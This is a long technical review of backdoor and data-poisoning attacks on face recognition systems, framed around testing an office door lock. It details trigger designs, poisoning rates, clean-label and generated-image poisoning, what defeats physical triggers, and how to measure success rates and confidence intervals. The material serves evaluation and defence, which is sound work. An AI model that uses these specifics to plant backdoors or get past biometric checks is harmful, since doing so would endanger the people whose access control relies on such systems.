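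Moving, rotating or partly covering the square reduced the attack's success rate the most. Shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did. Hiding the upper left or the inner part reduced the rate more than hiding the same number of pixels elsewhere. Changing the sharpness had almost no effect. Some changes increased the rate, including higher contrast, greater opacity and a shift towards the centre of the picture. The result for the shift agrees with what Wenger and colleagues found for earrings. Every change that pushed the success rate below one half was visible.

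They also found that some of the attacker's successes had little to do with the trigger. In photos where the face was small enough not to touch the square, the original clean model recognised only 54% of people. Even without a trigger, the backdoored model assigned 32% of these photos to the target, compared with 3% to 6% of the other photos. A tester who counts only how often the model picks the target on triggered images would attribute all of these cases to the trigger. Running the same photos through the backdoored model without the trigger shows how often it picks the target anyway.

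For a physical test, Pasquini and Böhme printed the square, mounted it on a stiff board with a handle, and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed trigger worked about as often as the digital one for the same shift, size or rotation, though the model was usually less confident. However, the volunteers had guidance that someone at an office door would not have. They could see themselves on a screen with a red frame that showed where to hold the board, and the program took the picture when the board lined up with the frame.

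### Printed triggers and a sticky note in a complete system

Testing a face classifier alone leaves out the detector and the antispoofer, either of which can stop an attack. In 2026, Le Roux and colleagues published tests of physical triggers on complete systems. They used an ordinary webcam and began with two backdoors in the face detector, printing the triggers on white paper.

The first backdoor makes the detector report a face where there is only a printed pattern. When an insider enrolled with the pattern and an attacker later presented the same pattern, more than 95% of attempts got through the whole system. This high rate is not very surprising, because the detector cuts out the pattern as if it were a face, and the extractor then compares two pictures of much the same thing. The second backdoor, described earlier, makes the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth. In front of the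 camera, the detector flickered between the right and wrong positions, and the attack was too unwieldy for Le Roux and colleagues to measure a survival rate.

Their third experiment used a beige sticky note, a trigger they named "Faux-It". They took 20 photos of a note held at different angles, cut out the note and pasted it into training images with random variations. The variations teach the model to respond to the note in general rather than to a single picture of it. They used this data to plant an all-to-one backdoor in an extractor. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with digitally added notes, and the extractor recognised ordinary faces about as well as the other extractors in the study.

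Le Roux and colleagues then joined this extractor to a clean detector and a clean antispoofer. They photographed their ten volunteers over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day. When both photos came from the same day, about 70% of attempts got through the whole system. When the photos came from different days, only around 20% did. They attribute the drop to changes in photo conditions, such as the lighting.

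They also mistreated the note to see what would stop it from working. It failed when they

- held it so that a hand hid two or more of its sides;
- crossed it out with a pen;
- drew over two or more of its sides;
- drew a large circle on it, whether filled in or empty;
- squeezed it between the fingers so that the light fell on it unevenly.

They conclude from this that the backdoor needs clean edges and a large area of beige. The pasted notes in the training images probably had both.

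For the office lock, the 20% figure is more relevant, because the attacker usually arrives on a later day than the insider enrolled, and in different light. But the attacker may get several tries. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The true chance is probably lower, because tries made a minute apart share the same lighting and enrolled picture, so they would tend to fail together. A lock that blocks further attempts after two or three failures would reduce the chance further.

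Both figures apply to one trigger, one extractor and ten people, and they are rough because there were so few pairs. They also combine the results of all three stages. If 70% of attempts survive, each stage must let through at least 70% of the attempts that reach it, but a survival rate of 20% could come from an antispoofer that rejects many attempts, from embeddings that are too far apart, or from both. A tester who repeats the experiment should record the result after each stage and make the usual comparisons without the note and with a clean extractor.

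Attacks outside face recognition can also succeed much less often in front of a camera than they do digitally. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that match images with captions, using a small pattern like a QR code as the trigger. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time digitally and 65.03% physically.

### Pasted, photographed and generated training images

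To plant a backdoor triggered by a physical object, the tester needs training images that show the object. Photographing many people with it takes a lot of work, but Wenger and colleagues found that pasting pictures of the object onto photos was good enough. They trained on photos of faces with sunglasses and bandanas pasted on, and real sunglasses and bandanas then triggered the backdoor about as often as pasted ones.

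More recent results are much less favourable. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026), Dao, Doan and Wong trained a classifier to recognise 100 people, using a training set that included 30 poisoned images (0.29% of the total). When those images were real photos of a person wearing sunglasses, labelled with the target's name, real sunglasses triggered the backdoor 99.5% of the time. When the sunglasses were pasted into the poisoned images, real ones triggered it 17.3% of the time. Both figures come from retraining the whole network; when only the last layer was retrained, the figure for pasted sunglasses was 72.7%.

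The two studies may be compatible. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last layers and poisoned up to 40% of the training set, and a weak imitation of the real trigger may be enough when it appears in so many images. With few poisoned images, the model seems to memorise the pasted picture and then fails to recognise the real object. A planted-backdoor test that uses only a few images with pasted triggers could therefore make a training process look safer than it is.

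Dao and colleagues' main result is that poisoning can work without a visible trigger in the training set. The attacker takes correctly labelled photos of the target and changes each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, so that training on them has nearly the same effect on the weights as training on mislabelled photos of the trigger. Someone checking the training set for odd stickers or wrong labels would find neither. With the best version of the method and the whole network retrained, real sunglasses triggered the backdoor 99.1% of the time and a fake beard 100%. In an animal classifier, a tennis ball next to a cat made the model answer "koala" 75% of the time, and a phone made it answer "red panda" 62% of the time.

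These figures are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. Dao and colleagues measured success on all of the trigger photos, including the half they had used to compute the changes. The attacker also has to know the design of the victim's network. When they computed the changes on one network and trained a network of a different design, success with the tennis ball fell from 82% to less than 1%. Computing the changes on four designs at once solved this, but the victim's network was always one of those four.

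Using image-generating models is a middle way between pasting triggers and photographing them. Wang and colleagues built a process in which a language model suggests objects that would look natural in the pictures, an image-editing model draws one into each picture, and a third model checks the result. If the object looks wrong, the editing model redraws it. The object's shape, size and lighting vary a little from picture to picture to suit the scene. In a test, 40 people did hardly better than guessing at telling dogs with a generated harness from dogs with a real one.

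They also tried the method at a 1% poison rate on a face recognition model that compares embeddings. The table gives the percentage of triggered pairs that the model wrongly accepted as the target person.

| Trigger | Digital | Printed and photographed | Real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana, generated | 99.0 | 94.5 | 91.6 |
| Green glasses, generated | 91.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| Green glasses, blended | 91.3 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
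| Chessboard patch | 84.8 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
| Sine wave | 48.9 | 48.0 | – |
| Warping | 49.1 | 47.5 | – |

The generated and blended glasses worked equally well on the screen, but the generated ones worked much better when people wore real green glasses, probably because their training images were more varied. The table has no row for a clean model, so it is unclear how many of these pairs would have matched without a backdoor. This matters most for the sine wave and the warp, whose figures of just under 50% may not reflect a working backdoor.

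With this process, the tester doesn't have to photograph volunteers for the training set and can easily try many objects. But it doesn't always produce enough usable pictures. When Wang and colleagues tried to add food bags to pictures of dogs, so few of the edited pictures passed the check that the actual poison rate fell well short of the planned 10%.

Testing with generated images doesn't replace the physical test. In the dog classifier, a generated red flower worked on 96% of digital images at a poison rate of 5%, but a real red flower worked on only 65 of 100 photos that Wang and colleagues took by hand. An image model can draw a bandana in plausible light, but the tester still has to find out how the office's camera records a real one. Wang and colleagues also tested the face model without an antispoofer. For the lock, one person would have to enrol with a real object in front of the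 real camera, and another would have to return with that object on a different day.

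## How should the results be measured?

The main result of a trigger test is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the wrong answer the tester aimed for. This rate can mislead on its own, because a model that matches every person with every other person scores perfectly without having a backdoor. Chance matters too, since a lock that stays shut in 300 consecutive trials may still wrongly open far more often than its specification allows. The tester therefore also has to measure how well the model does its ordinary job, what the trigger does to a model without a backdoor, and how much the result could vary by chance.

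### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

For an image classifier, let t be the target label. The two basic measures are:

attack success rate = triggered images that the model labels t ÷ all triggered images

clean accuracy = ordinary images that the model labels correctly ÷ all ordinary images

Both counts in the first formula should leave out images whose true label is already t. Suppose a backdoor failed completely, and the tester has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. If the tester includes the 100 images from the target class and the model labels them correctly, the attack appears to succeed 10% of the time.

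If someone tries to remove a backdoor, both measures matter at once. The TrojAI programme combined them in a score called fidelity, which Reese and colleagues define as

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

where ASR is the attack success rate. Say a repair cuts the success rate from 98% to 10% but lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%. Its fidelity is (88/98) × (90/95) ≈ 0.85. A second repair that leaves accuracy alone but only cuts the success rate to 15% also scores about 0.85. A lock's owner might care a great deal which of the two they got, so the tester should report the separate numbers as well.

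### The same measures for face matching

For open-set face recognition, testers count wrongly accepted pairs instead. Let a and b be photos of two different people, and let T(a) be photo a with the trigger added. Three rates then differ only in who wears the trigger:

ordinary false acceptance rate = share of pairs in which a matches b

all-to-one success rate = share of pairs in which T(a) matches T(b)

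master-face success rate = share of pairs in which T(a) matches b

Le Roux and colleagues use the second and third rates, and the choice between them can reverse a result. They tried to plant a master-face backdoor in an extractor called MobileFaceNet, using a small patch and shuffled identity labels. The extractor matched practically none of the pairs in their validation sets when only one face had the patch, but 100% when both did. An attack success rate for this model can't be interpreted without knowing which faces had the patch.

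All three rates, and the counterpart of clean accuracy, also depend on the matching threshold. Testers usually set the threshold to give a fixed ordinary false acceptance rate, then measure how many genuine pairs the system rejects. This can reveal differences that don't show up in plain accuracy. On one standard set of face pairs, a clean MobileFaceNet was 99.6% accurate and one with a patch backdoor was 99.5% accurate. On a harder set, with the threshold set to accept one in every 10,000 false pairs, the clean version rejected 15.3% of genuine pairs and the backdoored one 20.1%. The backdoor may not have caused the increase, since each figure comes from a single training run, and in another extractor, GhostFaceNet, the rejection rate fell from 30.7% to 26.3% after the same kind of poisoning.

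For a complete system, the survival rate also accounts for attempts that the detector or antispoofer stops. Models that search or select images need different measures.

### What the trigger does without a backdoor

A trigger may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the backdoor, as the sine wave showed earlier. The table extends that comparison to five extractors. It gives the percentage of pairs of different people that each extractor matched when both faces had the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues measured this in complete systems, counting only faces that passed the detector and the antispoofer.

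| Extractor | Wave, clean | Wave, backdoored | Patch, clean | Patch, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 89.6 | 95.3 | 2.9 | 97.8 |
| GhostFaceNet | 66.6 | 96.1 | 4.6 | 97.5 |
| IRSE50 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 0.5 | 95.6 |
| ResNet50 | 64.7 | 95.6 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| RobFaceNet | 95.5 | 95.7 | 11.5 | 97.9 |

In MobileFaceNet, the backdoor added about 95 percentage points to the patch's success rate but only about 6 to the wave's, so it explains little of the wave's success. Raw success rates can also rank backdoors in the wrong order. The wave's success rate was lowest on IRSE50, at 48%, but the backdoor added 27 points there and almost nothing on RobFaceNet.

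Subtracting the clean rate works poorly when that rate is near 100%, because there is little room for an increase. The clean MobileFaceNet already matched 89.6% of the wave pairs, and the backdoored one may have matched about half of the remaining 10.4%. The wave is therefore a poor trigger for measuring backdoors in this extractor, and the small increase doesn't prove that the backdoor is weak.

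The comparison is also only approximate. The clean figures come from spoofed faces, which Le Roux and colleagues used to test backdoored antispoofers, while the backdoored figures come from live faces. The share of faces that got through the antispoofer also differed. The patch covered more than twice as much of the face for the backdoored figures (15 pixels wide on a 112-pixel image) as for the clean ones (20 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image).

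These differences probably don't explain the main result. Spoofed faces with the small patch rarely matched, so spoofing alone can't account for the 89.6%. One failed attempt to plant the patch backdoor in MobileFaceNet with correctly labelled images provides a rough check on the patch figures. That extractor matched only 4.1% of live pairs with the larger patch.

Le Roux and colleagues don't report how often the clean extractors matched different people with no trigger, which would be useful to know. The clean extractors' patch figures are all close to their false rejection rates, which ran from 0.7% for IRSE50 to 12.2% for RobFaceNet. That would make sense if the patch had no effect and the threshold was near the point where false matches and false rejections are equally common. A door lock would normally have a much stricter threshold, and the wave might then match far fewer pairs on a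 clean extractor.

A tester can avoid most of these doubts by using the same photos and the same threshold throughout and adding several reference conditions:

- the same trigger on a clean model, to see what the pattern does without a backdoor;
- the suspect model without a trigger, to see how often it gives the wrong answer anyway;
- new random pixels in the same place, to see whether the model responds to this pattern or to any busy patch;
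- a plain black patch of the same size, to see the effect of hiding that part of the face;
- an ordinary obstruction, such as a hand, a scarf or a pair of glasses.

The clean model should have the same design and training as the suspect one. For the backdoored extractors of Le Roux and colleagues, the fairest reference would be a clean extractor given the same 70 extra training passes on unpoisoned data. The office with the door lock can't train a matching clean model, and a borrowed one is a risky substitute. If the lock matched 80% of pairs with a wave, it would look backdoored compared with the clean IRSE50, which matched 21.0%, but not compared with the clean RobFaceNet, which matched 95.5%.

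In a planted-backdoor test, the tester should also repeat the training, because chance can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained the same backdoored classifiers five times from different random starting points. The success rates of three attacks varied by less than half a percentage point, but that of WaNet, the warping attack described earlier, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

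### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose the office tries a sticker on its lock 300 times and the door never opens. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper limit, the tester looks for the success rate p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is about 1%. When there are no successes, the rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. The common textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), fails in this case because it runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the sticker never works.

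A limit of 1% is low enough to rule out the kind of backdoor an attacker would want. If the sticker worked 20% of the time, as the beige note did across different days, the chance of 14 independent attempts all failing would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Fourteen failures in a row would therefore be enough to reject a 20% rate at the 95% level.

But the same 1% limit is almost no use for checking that the lock meets a permitted false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, because it is a hundred times higher. If a sticker raised the rate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the tester would still see no successes in 300 trials about 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a success.

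The standard depends on whether the tester treats the sticker as an ordinary impostor attempt or as an attack with an object, such as a mask or photo. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, sets out how laboratories should test face and fingerprint systems for the group's certification. The 2025 revision added a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 to the rules for vendors that vouch for their own products. Attacks with objects are measured separately, by the share of impostor attempts with one type of object that the whole system accepts. A 2021 revision set thresholds of 15% and 7% for this share, depending on the level of certification. A sticker that works 1% of the time would be well within those thresholds but 100 times over the false acceptance limit. The tester should decide before the test which comparison matters.

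All of these calculations assume independent trials, and 300 attempts by the same two people are not independent. If their faces are easy to tell apart, the lock may reject them every time and still accept others. Testing every photo against every other doesn't make the trials independent. The 2,088,960 pairs that Le Roux and colleagues used came from only 256 people, and each person appears in 16,320 of them. If one person matched everyone else while wearing the trigger, and no other pair matched, the success rate would be 0.8%. With ten people, as in their sticky-note test, one such person could produce a 20% success rate.

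Suppose those ten people had nine photos each and the extractor matched none of the 3,645 possible pairs of photos of different people. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.08% on the match rate. But ten people form only five pairs if nobody appears twice, and no matches in five trials gives a limit of 45%. The first limit is far too low, and the second is too high because the other pairs add some information.

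How much they add depends on how strongly pairs that share a person tend to succeed or fail together. For G people with equal numbers of photos, let Y₁₂ be the share of photo pairs of persons 1 and 2 that match. The variance of the measured rate is

2/(G(G − 1)) × [Var(Y₁₂) + 2(G − 2)·Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)]

If the pairs were independent, the covariance would be zero and only the first term in the brackets would remain. With 256 people, the multiplier 2(G − 2) is 508, so a correlation of 0.01 between pairs that share a person makes the variance about six times as large and the interval about two and a half times as wide.

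Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, compared six ways of calculating these intervals. In one simulation, they gave two algorithms the same underlying false acceptance rate and tested them on 50 people with five images each. Three of the six methods produced intervals that could lead a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse. Two of those three were versions of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at random, and both are used in face recognition research. Bootstraps also fail when there are no successes, because every resample has none either. The only method that was reliable in all their experiments was the Wilson interval, a standard alternative to the textbook formula, with its variance corrected for people and photos that appear in more than one comparison.

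Recruiting more people helps the office more than taking more photos of the same ones. A 2017 draft of the FIDO Alliance's requirements set a minimum of 123 different people. A small office can't easily match that, so it should at least report the number of people and days along with the number of attempts.

### How well hidden is the backdoor?

Researchers often call a backdoor stealthy because people don't notice the trigger. A guard at the door may well overlook a sticky note, but the supplier's engineers can also examine what happens inside the model. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published a study of how closely these kinds of stealth are related. They tested ten attacks on four sets of small images and three network designs, with most comparisons on one design, ResNet18. They looked for traces of each backdoor in three places.

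The first measurements are of the picture itself, covering how much the trigger changes the pixels and how different the result should look to a person. These measures can disagree. On one set of images, a small patch changed the pixels by a total of 13.2, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness, and changed its most altered pixel by 0.81. An attack called BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour shades in the whole picture, had a larger total of 24.6 but changed no pixel by more than about 0.02, so the patch is much easier to see despite its smaller total.

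Next, they looked at the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each image. If the activations for triggered images form a tight cluster away from those for ordinary images, a defender can find the triggered images by looking for that cluster. Finally, they searched the weights for channels (groups of weights that each detect one feature) that respond unusually strongly to the trigger or have an unusually large effect on the answer.

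The table shows six of the attacks. Each score is an average rank among the attacks tested, from 0 for the faintest traces to 1 for the strongest.

| Attack | Trigger | Picture | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour shades | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Computed pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
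| Grond | Computed pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Patch, with weights edited directly | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack is the hardest to see, but inside the model it is about as conspicuous as the crude patch of BadNets. Narcissus changes the picture more than any other attack in the study but leaves fairly faint traces in the model. No attack was the best hidden in all three places. Across 76 combinations of attack, image set and poison rate, the average correlation between traces in the picture and traces in the weights was slightly negative, at −0.24. Its 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relation. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole attacks instead of single combinations, because versions of the same attack aren't independent.

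A backdoor can also appear well hidden because it doesn't work. At a low poison rate on one image set, BppAttack succeeded only 1% of the time, and the triggered images hardly differed from ordinary ones inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues therefore ranked the attacks again, first without the combinations that succeeded less than 60% of the time, then without those below 80%. The best-hidden attack in each place they measured stayed the same. The 80% cutoff left only one combination each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so they retrained both attacks 14 more times, and on most measures their traces stayed fainter than those of four other attacks.

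Getting past one defence doesn't prove that a backdoor is well hidden, either. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences and found that each tended to respond to the kind of trace it was designed to find. They recommend that anyone who calls a backdoor stealthy report its success rate, the model's clean accuracy and at least one measure from each of the three places.

The supplier could do this in a planted-backdoor test, where it knows the trigger and has the poisoned images. The office mostly can't, because only one of the measures inside the model can be computed from the weights alone. That measure estimates how strongly each channel can affect the answer, and it varied by about 17% between training runs of the same attack. The study also covered only classifiers of small everyday pictures, so it's unclear whether the rankings would be the same for a face extractor.

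## What have planted backdoors shown about face recognition?

Planting a backdoor in a single face recognition model is easy. Getting a person with the trigger through a complete system is harder, because the face has to pass the detector and the antispoofer before the system compares it with enrolled pictures. The early experiments left out the detector and antispoofer and used classifiers with a fixed list of names, so they are the least informative about a deployed system such as a face recognition door lock.

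### Closed-set classifiers

In a closed-set attack, the attacker makes the model confuse people on its list. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who adds subtle make-up to training photos of James Bond and labels them "Donald Trump", so the model learns to identify Bond as Trump when he wears the make-up. The experiments with sunglasses, tattoos and photo filters described earlier worked much the same way, mostly with about ten people on the list.

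Training on more people doesn't prevent the attack, but it makes small triggers less reliable. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024), Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues trained networks on almost 500,000 photos of more than 10,000 people. For each network, they picked an impostor and a victim at random, stamped a trigger on copies of the impostor's photos and labelled the copies as the victim. A large checkerboard on the cheek succeeded 98.7% of the time on average. A small white square with a black pixel in it succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the results varied so much between networks (the standard deviation was 43 percentage points) that few were close to the average. The small square is harder to learn because the network has to give very different answers to two nearly identical photos.

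Unnervik and colleagues also checked whether each network still recognised the victim, and the impostor when the trigger was absent. Some networks had high accuracy and a high attack success rate but failed to recognise one of the two. Ordinary accuracy can't reveal this, because one person among 10,000 hardly affects it. The researchers kept only networks that scored at least 80% on all four measures, which left 23 with the large trigger and 6 with the small one.

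### From names to embeddings

The lock's extractor has no list of names, so methods designed for classifiers may not work on it. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tried closed-set attacks on several well-known face recognition models. The attacks worked in simple classification but performed poorly in open-set recognition. The researchers then designed a new loss (the quantity that training minimizes), called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, and the models trained with it learned backdoors. But only an attacker who controls the training, such as a contractor, can change the loss.

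Le Roux and colleagues later showed that poisoned photos are enough to plant a backdoor. This is possible because developers train an open-set extractor as a classifier. They add a layer that assigns each photo to one of the people in the training set, then remove it after training. This layer gives each person a direction in the embedding space and scores a photo by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

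Modern training methods also lower the right person's score before comparing it with other people's scores. The version used for the MobileFaceNet extractor subtracts a fixed margin from the right person's cosine similarity. Suppose the margin is 0.35 and a photo scores 0.7 for the right person and 0.5 for someone else. Training then compares 0.35 with 0.5, so it counts the photo as an error and separates the two people further.

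To plant an all-to-one backdoor, the researchers added the trigger to photos of random people and labelled them all as one target person. Because these photos share only the trigger, the extractor learns to move the embedding of any face with the trigger towards the target's direction. It still does so after the developers remove the extra layer. If an insider and an attacker both wear the trigger, their embeddings are close together, although neither was in the training set or looks like the target. In all five extractor designs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with both a small patch and a wave over the whole face.

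These results don't necessarily contradict those of Voth and colleagues. The closed-set attacks in their comparison used models trained to tell apart at most 100 people, and those models were also poor at ordinary recognition. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned a training set containing thousands of people, the kind developers normally use to train an extractor.

The attack was much less reliable when the training photos were correctly labelled. When the researchers put the patch only on photos of the target person, MobileFaceNet matched at most 3.5% of triggered pairs. When they used a large patterned mask instead of the patch, it matched 100%. This is likely because the extractor can recognise the target behind a small patch without learning the patch, while the mask hides so much of the face that the pattern is easiest to learn.

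The batch size may explain why, as described earlier, the patch backdoor took hold at a poison rate of 0.05% but failed at 0.01%. Training used batches of 1,024 images, so the average number of poisoned images in a batch was

1,024 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.51 at the higher rate, and 1,024 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.10 at the lower.

At the higher poisoning rate, the chance that a batch contained at least one poisoned image was 1 − 0.9995¹⁰²⁴, or about 40%, and the backdoor took hold. At the lower rate, the chance was about 10%, and the backdoor failed. This fits the researchers' explanation that the extractor forgets the trigger between poisoned batches. But a lower rate also means fewer poisoned images in total, which could be the cause instead. Repeating the test with a different batch size would help to separate the two explanations.

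### Why master faces are so hard to plant

A master-face backdoor would be worse for the office, because the attacker would need no insider. Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways to plant one. They first put the trigger on random photos and shuffled the names. In the second method, they left the names alone and changed the loss, adding a penalty for the distance between triggered and ordinary embeddings:

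L = L_face + λ · (average of ‖e_clean − e_triggered‖²)

L_face is the usual loss, e_clean and e_triggered are embeddings of faces without and with the trigger, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Their best result, the 15.2% mentioned earlier, came from shuffled names. The changed loss reached at most 9.4%, even though that attacker controls the training. Part of both figures is probably ordinary false matching, since both came from GhostFaceNet, which was also among the least accurate extractors on ordinary faces.

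Geometry offers one explanation. Suppose the embeddings of the enrolled people all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is roughly what training aims for. For any other embedding of length 1, the squares of its cosines with all these people can add up to at most 1. If a match requires a cosine of at least c, the embedding can match n people only if

n · c² ≤ 1

With a threshold of 0.35, n is at most 8, however many people are enrolled. Real embeddings aren't exactly at right angles, so the true limit is less strict, but a good extractor still makes it hard for any one face to resemble everyone. An all-to-one backdoor avoids this problem because the two triggered faces only have to be close to each other.

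The earlier MobileFaceNet example, in which shuffled names accidentally produced something like an all-to-one backdoor, was typical. When tested alone, all five extractors matched at least 95.5% of pairs in which both faces had the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that attackers could reuse failed master-face backdoors as all-to-one backdoors, and that they survive in complete systems about as well as purpose-built ones. The survival claim holds for the wave trigger in several extractors but not for the patch. In a complete system, the MobileFaceNet with shuffled names matched only 2.4% of patch pairs, compared with 97.8% for the purpose-built backdoor.

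### Twenty complete systems

Le Roux and colleagues tested backdoors in complete systems by combining two face detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors in every possible way, for a total of 20 systems. Each test had at most one backdoored model. They used 15 attack scenarios: four against the detector, four against the antispoofer and seven against the extractor. One of the extractor attacks, described below, doesn't tamper with the model. The triggers were patches, waves, a pair of glasses and patterned masks, all added digitally.

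They trained each kind of model on a standard public dataset for its task. They tested the models on the 2,048 live photos of 256 people mentioned earlier. For the backdoored antispoofers, they added 2,048 spoofed photos, such as photos of prints and screens.

Their main measure, the survival rate, is a product of three numbers:

survival rate = share of triggered faces that the detector finds × share of those that the antispoofer passes as live × share of the remaining pairs that the extractor matches

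For the first number they use average precision, a standard score for detectors. For the detector backdoor described earlier, in which a wave makes the alignment step rotate the face wrongly, the survival rate was

0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 ≈ 93.4%

For a patch backdoor in the extractor, it was

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 19.8%

Tested alone, this extractor matched 100% of triggered pairs. In the complete system, only about a fifth of the faces reached it, but it did nearly as well on those.

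The table shows the main results for the system with the MobileNetV1 detector, the AENet antispoofer and the MobileFaceNet extractor. All figures are percentages.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | Detector | Antispoofer | Extractor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced features | Wave | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Detector, misplaced features | Patch | 99.5 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
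| Detector, invented face | Wave | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Antispoofer | Wave | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Antispoofer | Patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Extractor | Patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |

The formula includes the detector and the antispoofer only once, although both the insider at enrolment and the attacker at the door have to get past them. The survival rate therefore describes one attempt by the attacker after the insider has enrolled successfully. If the insider also had only one attempt, the patch figure would fall to (0.990 × 0.205)² × 0.978, or about 4%. An insider can usually keep trying, though, so 19.8% is the more useful number.

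The wave results are weaker evidence of the backdoor's effect than they seem, because a clean MobileFaceNet also matched 89.6% of wave pairs in the earlier comparison. With that rate, the formula gives 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896, or about 67%, for a system with no backdoor, compared with 71.3% for the backdoored extractor. For the patch, the same calculation gives 0.6% without a backdoor and 19.8% with one, so the patch result is much stronger evidence, despite the lower survival rate.

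The highest figure also depends on which antispoofer the system has. The next table gives the range of survival rates, in per cent, across the ten systems with each antispoofer.

| Backdoored model and trigger | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced features, wave | 81.7–93.9 | 0.7–1.6 |
| Detector, invented face, wave | 68.3–72.3 | 72.9–84.1 |
| Antispoofer, wave | 19.3–91.5 | 18.5–84.9 |
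| Extractor, wave | 35.9–78.3 | 34.8–68.6 |
| Extractor, patch | 17.7–19.9 | 19.8–20.8 |

Neither antispoofer had a backdoor in these tests. MobileNetV2 rejected nearly all of the wrongly rotated faces, while AENet accepted nearly all of them, so a tester who tried only one would have called the attack either harmless or devastating. The invented-face attack was the most consistent, with a survival rate of at least 68% in all 20 systems. It may be less useful to an attacker, who has to show the camera a printed pattern where a guard would expect a face.

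Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored model is enough to compromise a whole system. Their results support this for some combinations of model and trigger, but a company can't assume that the same is true of its own system.

### Why the antispoofer stops many triggers

Adding a patch appears to have lowered AENet's acceptance of live faces from 96.0% to 20.5%, and MobileNetV2's from 85.4% to 21.4%. This assumes that the column the paper labels as the false rejection rate actually shows the share of faces accepted. It almost certainly does, because an antispoofer that rejected 96% of real people would be useless, and AENet's error rate in a separate test was 2.8%.

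The antispoofers were trained to detect signs of a print or a screen, not backdoors, and a square of random pixels with sharp edges probably resembles those signs. The patterned mask did no better than the patch with AENet, at 20.4%. The faint wave did much better, at 79.4%, perhaps because it has no edges and leaves the face visible.

A real object might also get past the antispoofer more often than a pasted one. In the sticky-note experiment, about 70% of same-day attempts got through a system with AENet, so AENet must have accepted at least 70% of those faces. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the trigger and the people were different. But a tester who relies on pasted patches could overestimate how much protection the antispoofer gives.

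Some systems also reject blurred or badly lit faces before they reach the antispoofer. Le Roux and colleagues added a ready-made image-quality filter of this kind and tested three backdoored extractors. The filter let through 90.3% of faces with the patch trigger, 79.1% with the mask and 70.2% with the wave, so it was no substitute for a defence against backdoors.

The survival rates from this test are hard to interpret. The patch's survival rate was 51.3% with the filter and 19.8% without it, even though an extra filter can only remove faces. With the filter, about 54% of the detected faces (90.3% × 59.4%) passed both the filter and the antispoofer, but the antispoofer alone had passed only 20.5%. The two tests must have used different images or settings, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the filter helped the attack.

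### Backdoors in the antispoofer

When tested alone, the backdoored antispoofers of Le Roux and colleagues passed at least 99.9% of spoofed faces with the trigger. In a complete system, the detector and the alignment step change the picture first, and the results were more mixed. The backdoored AENet models passed 97.7% of spoofs with the wave but only 43.3% of those with the patch. Without any trigger, these two models passed 14.4% and 18.8% of spoofs. (These figures come from the same mislabelled column.)

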